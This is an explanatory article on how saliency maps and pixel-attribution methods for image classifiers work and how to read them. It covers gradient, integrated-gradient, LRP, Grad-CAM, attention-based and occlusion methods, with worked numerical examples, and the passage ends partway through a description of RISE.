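# Interpreting pixel attributions and saliency maps in image models

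## What a saliency map is

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction about that image. A program gives every pixel a number and colours the pixel by that number. For a photograph that a model has labelled "gazelle", the map might be bright along the animal's neck and horns and dark over the grass. Researchers also call these pictures heatmaps or attribution maps, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several more names. An attribution score, or score for short, is the number a method assigns to one pixel, or to some larger unit, for one prediction.

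Researchers disagree about what the number means. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on what the maps are for. Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the inputs in the same order.

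### The model behind the map

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. The input for a 224 by 224 colour image is 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and the output is one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Many methods explain a class's logit rather than its probability, since the probability of "gazelle" can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made this point and introduced one of the earliest saliency maps for convolutional networks.

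A stack of layers connects the input to the output. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's activations, using weights set during training. A convolutional network does this with filters, small patterns of weights that slide across the image and respond to a local feature, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then mixes information among all the tokens.

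Methods for vision transformers often score patches instead of individual pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *LibraGrad* (2024) enlarges the grid of patch scores to the size of the image by interpolation, which produces smooth-looking detail that the method never computed. Some methods for convolutional networks also score a coarse grid, taken from a late layer, and stretch it over the image.

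A saliency method can score regions instead of single pixels. A region is any set of pixels that the method scores together, and a segmentation is the rule that divides the image into regions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists patches, whole objects and superpixels as possible regions. A superpixel is a group of adjacent pixels that look alike. Many methods also need a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the absence of a feature, often a black or blurred image.

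In computer vision, "saliency map" can also mean a prediction of where people will look in an image, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) tests models that make such predictions, which advertisers use in place of eye-tracking. These predictions can be checked against recordings of where people looked. On a laboratory benchmark of 15 young adults, one network ranked a place where a viewer had looked above a comparison place about nine times in ten. An attribution map can't be checked this way because it describes how a classifier works, and a classifier may depend on pixels that no person would look at.

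### From scores to a picture

Turning scores into colours takes several decisions, and each can change the viewer's impression. A method that works on raw pixel values gives three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, but the map shows only one. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compare four ways to combine them: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. If a pixel scores +3 in red, −3 in green and 0 in blue, the mean is 0 and leaves the pixel dark, while the largest absolute value is 3 and makes it bright. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value.

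A positive score counts for the class and a negative one against it. A map can show the two in different colours or ignore the sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest this is because a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a white background give gradients of opposite sign, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits because they are always white in the standard dataset.

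Normalizing means dividing the scores by a reference value so that they fit the colour range. If the reference is the largest score in the same map, the brightest pixel of every map gets the same shade, however weak its score. Tětková and colleagues recommend using a single reference value for a whole set of maps. A map can then come out blank, which is sometimes the right result. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) normalizes across images, and its maps for a curve-detecting unit highlight nothing in patches of even colour.

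Clipping limits how high or low the scores in a map can go. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues report that a map may be almost entirely black without a ceiling, so they cap scores at the 99th percentile. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) adds a floor at the 80th percentile, which makes about four fifths of the image look equally unimportant, even where the scores differ. Smoothing blends each pixel's score with those of its neighbours.

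Suppose four pixels in a row, A to D, have scores of +10, +2, −4 and +1. The table gives the strength of colour for each, where 1 is full colour, 0 is blank and a minus sign means a second colour.

| Rendering | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign kept, divided by the largest magnitude | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Absolute values | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
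| Absolute values, clipped at 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sign kept, divided by 100 (the largest score in another image) | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Each score averaged with its neighbours, sign kept | +1.0 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.25 |

Taking absolute values makes C the second brightest pixel, so it looks like evidence for the class even though its score counts against it. Setting negative scores to zero makes C disappear. Clipping makes A, B and C look equal. Smoothing shows D in the colour for negative scores, although its original score was positive. All six pictures come from the same four numbers, and viewers can't tell which one they are looking at if the caption doesn't say how it was rendered.

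### What people use the maps for

Most uses of saliency maps involve checking a model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a radiologist who would trust a cancer diagnosis more after learning that the model based it on tissue the radiologist also finds suspicious. A map can also expose a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. Others hope to learn about the world from the maps. If a model predicts a disease from data that nobody fully understands, the high-scoring inputs might suggest a hypothesis for an experiment. Haufe and colleagues also mention finding what to change to get a different outcome, but they doubt that current methods can reliably serve any of these purposes.

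Simonyan and colleagues entered a contest for drawing boxes around objects, using boxes derived from the saliency maps of a network trained with labels but no boxes. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner. The maps evidently carried information about where objects were, but locating an object and explaining a prediction are separate tasks. If a model relied on the grass in an image, an accurate map would highlight the grass. For safety work, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends attribution for triage, debugging and first audits, but calls it insufficient when someone needs an account of the internal computation.

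### What a reader can ask of a bright pixel

These uses require different facts about the pixel. One is whether the output would change if the pixel changed. The gradient shows this for very small changes. If *f* is the logit and *x* the image, the gradient has one entry *w*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ for each pixel value, and changing the image by a small amount δ changes the logit by roughly the sum of the products *w*ᵢδᵢ. This approximation holds only near the original image. Smilkov and colleagues note that a feature can have a strong effect overall but a gradient near zero, because the logit has levelled off and slight changes no longer affect it.

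A pixel's contribution to the output is different from the effect of slightly changing that pixel, even in a linear model. Suppose the model is *f* = 5*x*₁ + *x*₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and an image has *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 0.8. The output is five times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, but the first pixel contributes 5 × 0 = 0 to the total and the second contributes 0.8. Mucsányi and colleagues draw this distinction and warn that a contribution of zero does not make a feature unimportant.

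The zero depends on treating black as "absent". Against a white baseline the first pixel accounts for −5 and the second for −0.2. In both cases the scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output on the image and the output on the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

Here φᵢ is the score of input *i*, *d* is the number of inputs and *x*′ is the baseline. Taking absolute values for display breaks the sum, since the four invented scores add up to 9 with their signs and 17 without. The usual baseline for photographs is black. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, describe the result as baseline blindness, in which dark pixels get no credit because they match the baseline, even where they help make the object recognizable.

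Sarpong and Commey give an example with an interaction, a case where the effect of one input depends on another. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from baseline to image, gives each input ½ of the credit if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Neither result is a mistake, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

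A reader also has to know which output the score refers to. Elisha and colleagues contrast "Why husky?" with "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Fur texture may separate the two breeds but not help tell a dog from a cat, so a map that highlights fur could mislead someone thinking of the broader distinction.

A high score does not establish that a pixel is evidence about the label, which is what someone hoping to learn about the world will want to know. Haufe and colleagues construct a case with two inputs in which *x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂, where *y* is the label and *x*₂ is unrelated to it. For example, *x*₁ could be a pixel on the object, distorted by the lighting, and *x*₂ a background pixel that depends only on the lighting. The best model adds the two and recovers *y* exactly. It gives both pixels the same weight, though the background pixel by itself carries no information about the label. Statisticians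 call such an input a suppressor variable. Changing *x*₂ while holding *x*₁ fixed would change the output, so a high score for *x*₂ correctly reflects the model's sensitivity but would mislead someone who took it as evidence about the label.

A saliency map does not show whether a pixel belongs to something the model recognizes. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a bowl of ramen that a network correctly classifies as "soup bowl" with a probability of 50 percent. One method highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks; another highlights the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have responded to eggs together with chopsticks, or to the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, and the chapter concludes that nobody can tell from the maps. The maps only score locations, and the viewer supplies descriptions such as "chopsticks".

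Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), writing mainly about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer a given question. They trace many failures to evidence that answers a different question from the one in the claim. This error is easy to make with saliency maps because a bright pixel looks the same whichever quantity produced it.

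### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The distinction applies equally to image models. A map that outlines the gazelle is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model used the gazelle to make its prediction.

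*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the highlights with ones that people have marked by hand. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no correct answers to compare with, judged their maps partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background, which is a test of plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered bright specks in a raw gradient map might be noise or might accurately show what the network does, in which case cleaning them up would make the map worse. A map can also look sensible for reasons unrelated to the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that maps from five popular methods resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which has no access to the model.

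Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement from any test of faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also exclude improvements in users' performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not reflect its reasoning. The argument seems sound, but it leaves open how to test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers have to measure faithfulness by proxy, for example by deleting the bright pixels and checking whether the logit falls. The thesis *Enhancing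 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, for language models, the proxies rest on different assumptions, their results can vary with the task and the model, and validating faithfulness is still an open problem.

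## Scores computed by a backward pass through the network

Many saliency methods use backpropagation, the procedure that works back through the layers during training to find how each weight affects the error at the output. With the weights fixed, the same procedure can start from a logit and continue back to the pixels to find how each pixel affects that logit. The methods in this section differ in what they pass back from layer to layer, how often they repeat the calculation and where they stop.

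Many of the differences arise at one component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the gradient passes back unchanged, and 0 for negative inputs, so the gradient stops there.

### The plain gradient

The simplest score, which Simonyan and colleagues use, is the size of the gradient itself:

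score = |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|

A program runs the image forward through the network to get the logit *f*, then runs one backward pass to the pixel values. In a colour image, it keeps the largest of each pixel's three scores. The score measures how fast the logit would start to change if only that pixel changed slightly, not what would happen if the pixel were missing.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example in which the two questions have different answers:

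*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

As *x* rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger *x*. With a baseline of 0 and an input of *x* = 2, *x* is responsible for the whole rise in the output because it is the only input, yet the gradient there is 0 because the function has saturated. Something similar could happen in a classifier that needs only a little striped fur to give "tiger" its full score. In a photograph full of stripes, a slight change to any one of them would not change that score.

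Sundararajan and colleagues say this violates a basic requirement they call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score. A gradient of 0 fails this requirement even though it correctly describes the effect of a slight change. The gradient does meet their other requirement, implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same scores, even if they are built differently.

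### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

score = (1/*n*) × the sum over *n* copies of ∂*f*(*x* + ε)/∂*x*ᵢ

Here ε is random Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each copy. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. They saw little change in the maps beyond about 50 copies. They average because the gradient at a single image can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person.

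Sarpong and Commey show that if the scores keep their signs, their average estimates the gradient of a different, smoothed model, whose output at *x* is the original model's average output over noisy versions of *x*. Each score then measures how sensitive the smoothed model's output is to a small change in that pixel. Many implementations average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3. A variant called VarGrad uses the variance of the gradients, so it highlights pixels whose gradient varies widely across the noisy copies.

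Averaging does little to fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function. In the example above, if *x* ranges from 0 to 2 and the noise is 15 percent of that range, or 0.3, a noisy copy of *x* = 2 falls below 1, where the slope is 1, only about four times in ten thousand. The SmoothGrad score is therefore about 0.0004.

The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A pixel that is exactly black, for example, gets a value below black in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples and puts their share at up to 12.6 percent.

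### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted clearer pictures of what activates a unit deep inside a network. They changed the backward rule at every ReLU. Write *z* for the ReLU's input in the forward pass and *R* for the number that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. Guided backpropagation passes on

*R* if *z* > 0 and *R* > 0, and otherwise 0

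The ordinary gradient checks only *z*, while an earlier method, the deconvolutional network, checks only *R*. The table applies the three rules to four invented units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU (*z*) | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Number arriving from above (*R*) | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Passed on by the plain gradient | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by the deconvolutional network | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
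| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation drops negative numbers during the backward pass, which removes the units that lower the output. The pictures are sharp, but it is hard to say what the scores measure. Springenberg and colleagues, who proposed the method, note that the result is not a true gradient. In the model *f* = ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂), with both inputs positive, the gradient is +1 for the first input and −1 for the second. Guided backpropagation gives +1 and 0, so the second input seems irrelevant even though raising it lowers the output by the same amount. The method also does badly when researchers scramble the network's weights, a test described in a later section.

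### Gradient times input

To estimate a contribution instead of a sensitivity, one can multiply each gradient by the pixel's value:

φᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

This score is how much the logit would fall if pixel *i* were turned black and the gradient stayed constant throughout the change. The gradient stays constant in a linear model, such as the one in the previous section, but changes in most networks. In the saturation example, the score is 2 × 0 = 0, which is no better than the gradient alone.

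Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values also makes the maps look crisper, but part of that crispness comes from the image rather than the model. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white in the image can appear in the map even if the gradients have no edge there. If black is encoded as 0, every black pixel scores 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

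### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Instead of taking the gradient once, at the image, the method takes it at many points on the way from a baseline image *x*′ to the actual image *x*:

φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

With a black baseline, the images along the path are dimmed copies of the photograph, from black at α = 0 to full brightness at α = 1. The program computes a gradient for each copy, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The score measures how much of the change in output comes from pixel *i* when the whole image moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values.

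In the saturation example, *x* moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the total increase in the output.

The pixel scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), which the previous section called completeness. At each small step along the path, each pixel contributes its gradient times its change in value, and these contributions sum to the change in output. Over the whole path, each pixel's contributions add up to its score, and the changes in output add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Completeness also guarantees sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the entire change.

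A program can take only finitely many steps, and completeness gives a way to check whether it took enough. If it evaluates the saturation example at five evenly spaced points, *x* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5 percent of the correct total, and they advise checking the sum each time.

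Attributions computed along any path from the baseline to the image satisfy completeness, but different paths can divide the same total differently among the pixels. The argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Methods that average over several paths can also do this, including Shapley values, which the next section explains. For *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁ because it is the smaller input along the whole path and so limits the output. Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

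### The choice of baseline

The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) causes the baseline blindness mentioned earlier. With a black baseline, this factor is 0 for every black pixel, so the pixel's score is 0 whatever the gradients are. Integrated gradients with this baseline therefore cannot highlight a black object, and neither can gradient times input.

Suppose a model detects dark objects on light backgrounds by computing *f* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, where *x*₁ is a pixel on the object and *x*₂ is a pixel on the background. In the image, the object is black (*x*₁ = 0) and the background is white (*x*₂ = 1), so the output is 1. The output is 0 on any single-colour baseline.

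| Baseline | Score of the black object pixel | Score of the white background pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. A viewer who saw only the black-baseline map would conclude that the model relied on the background, while one who saw only the white-baseline map would conclude that it relied on the object.

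Black became the usual baseline for reasons Sundararajan and colleagues gave. A black image contains no objects, and the model's output on it is close to zero, so the scores add up to nearly the whole prediction. The researchers note that pure noise also contains no objects, but black gives cleaner pictures of edges.

Changing the baseline to another fixed colour only changes which pixels score zero. The average ImageNet training image is a uniform grey, as Sarpong and Commey note, and with that baseline grey pixels score zero. With a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline, edges and texture can receive scores because the blur removes them, but the middle of a large black object stays black and still scores zero. Expected gradients, another method in their survey, draws many baselines from the training images and averages the results. A black pixel then scores zero only if the gradients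 cancel out or nearly all the training images are black at that spot. The scores now divide up the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the training images.

The baseline also affects how to read the sign of a score. With a black baseline, a negative score means that brightening a pixel from black to its actual value lowered the output. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method with this baseline to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. They found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores at the edges, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. But a network that treated dark spots as a sign of disease would also produce negative scores inside the lesions.

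### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not use the gradient as its starting point. It takes the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule for one step is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ

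The backward pass distributes the relevance *R*ⱼ of unit *j* in the upper layer among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed to *j* in the forward pass. Unit *i*'s contribution, *z*ᵢⱼ, is its activation times the connecting weight.

Suppose an upper unit has relevance 5 and two inputs. The first input has activation 2 and weight 3, so it contributes 6. The second has activation 1 and weight −1, so it contributes −1. The contributions add up to 5, the same as the unit's relevance, so the inputs receive relevance of 6 and −1 and the total stays at 5. Because every layer preserves the total, the pixel scores add up to the logit. They show how the logit divides among the pixels if every unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what it received from each.

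The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5.9, a relevance of 1 is split into 60 and −59. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 30 and −29.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. The γ-rule instead gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0.25, the 6 and −1 of the earlier example become about 5.8 and −0.8, and the total stays at 5. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, and Sarpong and Commey report that these combinations match the model's behaviour better in experiments than any single rule.

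In a ReLU network without constant (bias) terms, applying LRP's ε-rule at every layer gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it has the same trouble with black pixels. The basic rule also fails to overcome saturation in Sundararajan and colleagues' own example, although they list LRP among the methods that do. At *x* = 2 the ReLU outputs 0 and the entire output of 1 comes from the constant term, so the rule has no contribution to pass back to the input. A related method, DeepLIFT, passes back differences from a baseline. The ReLU's output falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at *x* = 2, so DeepLIFT gives the input a score of 1.

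Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is

*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

*f* and *g* give equal outputs for every input, and both output 1 at *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1. In *f*, the final unit receives 3 from the first input and −1 from the second, so the basic rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In *g*, the subtraction happens earlier, so the final unit receives 2 and −1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the criticism and counts SmoothGrad among the methods it does not apply to. Sarpong and Commey are more lenient and consider LRP invariant for standard rules on particular kinds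 of network. The difference in scores between *f* and *g* should trouble someone studying how outputs depend on pixels, because training could have produced either network by chance, but someone studying the internal computation might expect two different computations to have different explanations.

Zimmermann and Loho (2026) try to recover what the backward pass loses at inactive units. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, they use the identity ReLU(*a* − *b*) = max(*a*, *b*) − *b* to rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks with no negative weights, without changing its outputs. When the original unit outputs 0, the two parts still hold the values of *a* and *b*, which versions of LRP and other methods can use.

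### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to complex things such as parts of objects but still have a position in the image. The layer's output is a stack of small grids called feature maps, one for each filter. If *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map and *Z* the number of cells in the grid, then

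α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) × the sum over all cells of ∂*f*/∂*A*ᵏ(cell)

score of a cell = ReLU(Σₖ α*ₖ* × *A*ᵏ(cell))

The program runs the image forward, passes the gradient of the logit back to the last convolutional layer and averages it over each feature map to get one weight per filter. It then adds up the feature maps using these weights, so a location scores high when the filters that on average raise the logit are active there. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because those locations probably belong to other classes. They also reversed the sign of the gradient to map the regions that count against a class.

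The grid is coarse. In a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last layer has 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The method computes only 49 scores, and the smooth contours in the usual picture come from interpolation. Even if the bright area seems to follow the outline of a dog's ear, the method has no information at that scale. A unit in the last layer also draws on an area of the image much larger than its cell, so a score can reflect pixels outside the cell.

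Averaging the gradient can also put the highlight in the wrong cell. For example, a feature map might have two cells with activations 4 and 1 and gradients −1 and +3. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM scores the cells 4 and 1. The first cell looks more important, even though raising its activation would lower the logit. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell, which gives −4 and 3, or 0 and 3 after negative values are set to zero. The problem does not arise in the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50, because the network averages each feature map over the grid before a linear classifier, which makes the gradient the same in every cell. If each cell's scores in that layer are summed across feature maps, the totals add up to the logit, apart from a constant, before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero.

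Grad-CAM maps depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat and the "dog" map highlights the dog, while guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for the two classes. To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two methods' maps together and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects each map depicted. The workers were right 61 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 percent with guided backpropagation. The fine lines in the combined map come from guided backpropagation, so they share its faults.

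### Attention weights in vision transformers

The attention weights in a vision transformer seem to provide a saliency map without extra computation. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of the other tokens' contents, and the attention weights are the weights in this average. They are positive and add up to one. Many models have an extra class token whose final state is the input to the classifier, so its attention to each patch could be displayed as the patch's importance. Each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. The simplest method averages the weights over all heads and layers, and *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses it as a point of comparison.

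An attention weight measures how much of a token's content the model mixes in, but not how that content affects the model's output. Suppose a model has one attention layer, its input has two patches, and the logits depend linearly on the layer's output.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Effect of its content on the "cat" logit, per unit of attention | 0.1 | 5 |
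| Contribution to "cat" | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Effect of its content on the "dog" logit, per unit of attention | 0.5 | −1 |
| Contribution to "dog" | 0.45 | −0.1 |

Patch 1 gets nine times as much attention as patch 2, but patch 2 contributes more than five times as much to "cat". The attention weights are the same for both classes, and they cannot show that patch 2 counts against "dog".

After the first layer, each token already contains information from other patches, so attention to a token no longer corresponds to attention to one place in the image. Attention rollout tries to track this mixing by averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents what a token keeps of itself, and multiplying the resulting matrices across layers. But *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this assumes information flows linearly and ignores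 the network's nonlinear steps. Rollout also still gives the same result for every class.

Gradients supply the missing information about the output. In the example above, the gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to an attention weight equals the effect in the second row, so multiplying the weight by the gradient gives the contribution. Following earlier work by Chefer and colleagues, *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) applies this idea to models that take images and text. Its method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix and rescales each row to sum to one. It then multiplies together the matrices from the last few layers. A patch scores highly if the connections leading from it have large weights and large positive gradients. In a deep network the product is only an approximation, because the effect of one weight depends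 on all the computation after it.

Researchers disagree about where in the process to use the gradient. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) objects that many combined methods use it only to weight each head or to adjust the scores separately, and argues that it should direct the flow of relevance from token to token. A simpler approach is to adapt Grad-CAM. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) take the token activations from a normalization step in the last block, arrange them in a grid and enlarge it to image size. If only the class token feeds the classifier, the chosen layer must come before the last attention step, because after that step the patch tokens have no influence on the logit and their gradients are zero.

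LRP needs new rules for transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the attention weight and the content. AttnLRP, a 2024 method described in *HiLRP* (2026), provides these rules. It assigns half of the relevance to the weight and half to the content. It also replaces the softmax that produces the weights with a linear approximation, and passes relevance unchanged through the layers that normalize each token's activations. Relevance can therefore reach the computation of the attention weights, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes, as well as the content.

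These rules preserve the total only in transformers where every token can attend to every other, according to *HiLRP*. Some newer designs restrict attention to neighbouring patches or merge patches between layers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of 13 attribution methods, finds that modern vision transformers break the assumptions behind existing families of methods. For example, attention rollout needs explicit attention matrices and usually a class token, and some models lack one or the other. Integrated gradients needs neither because it uses only the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, but it does need a baseline.

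## Scores computed by removing parts of the image

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel. Other methods make a large change by hiding part of the image, then run the model again and attribute the change in output to the hidden part. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods follow this pattern. They differ in how they remove features, which output they measure and how they combine measurements into one score per feature.

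Most of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, note that all removal-based methods satisfy implementation invariance, which LRP can violate. Removal-based methods are slow, however, because every altered image needs another run of the model.

### Sliding-window occlusion

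Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the network's top guess became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most.

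The size of the square limits the detail in the map. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran this method with a square of 64 by 64 pixels that moved 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the model. A pixel near the centre lies under 64 different squares. If the pixel's score is the average drop over those squares, the score also reflects the effect of removing its neighbours.

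Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the model to predict "dog", covering just one hardly changes the output, so both get scores near zero. This has the same cause as the saturation example for gradients.

### RISE

RISE hides many places at once, at random. The score of a pixel λ is the model's average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible:

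score(λ) = E[ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) | *M*(λ) = 1 ]

Here *I* is the image, *M* is a random mask with 1 for visible and 0 for black, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The output *f* is usually the probability of the class. A program estimates the average from *N* masks, each of which leaves a share *p* of the image visible:

score(λ) ≈ (1/(*Np*)) × Σᵢ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) × *M*ᵢ(λ)

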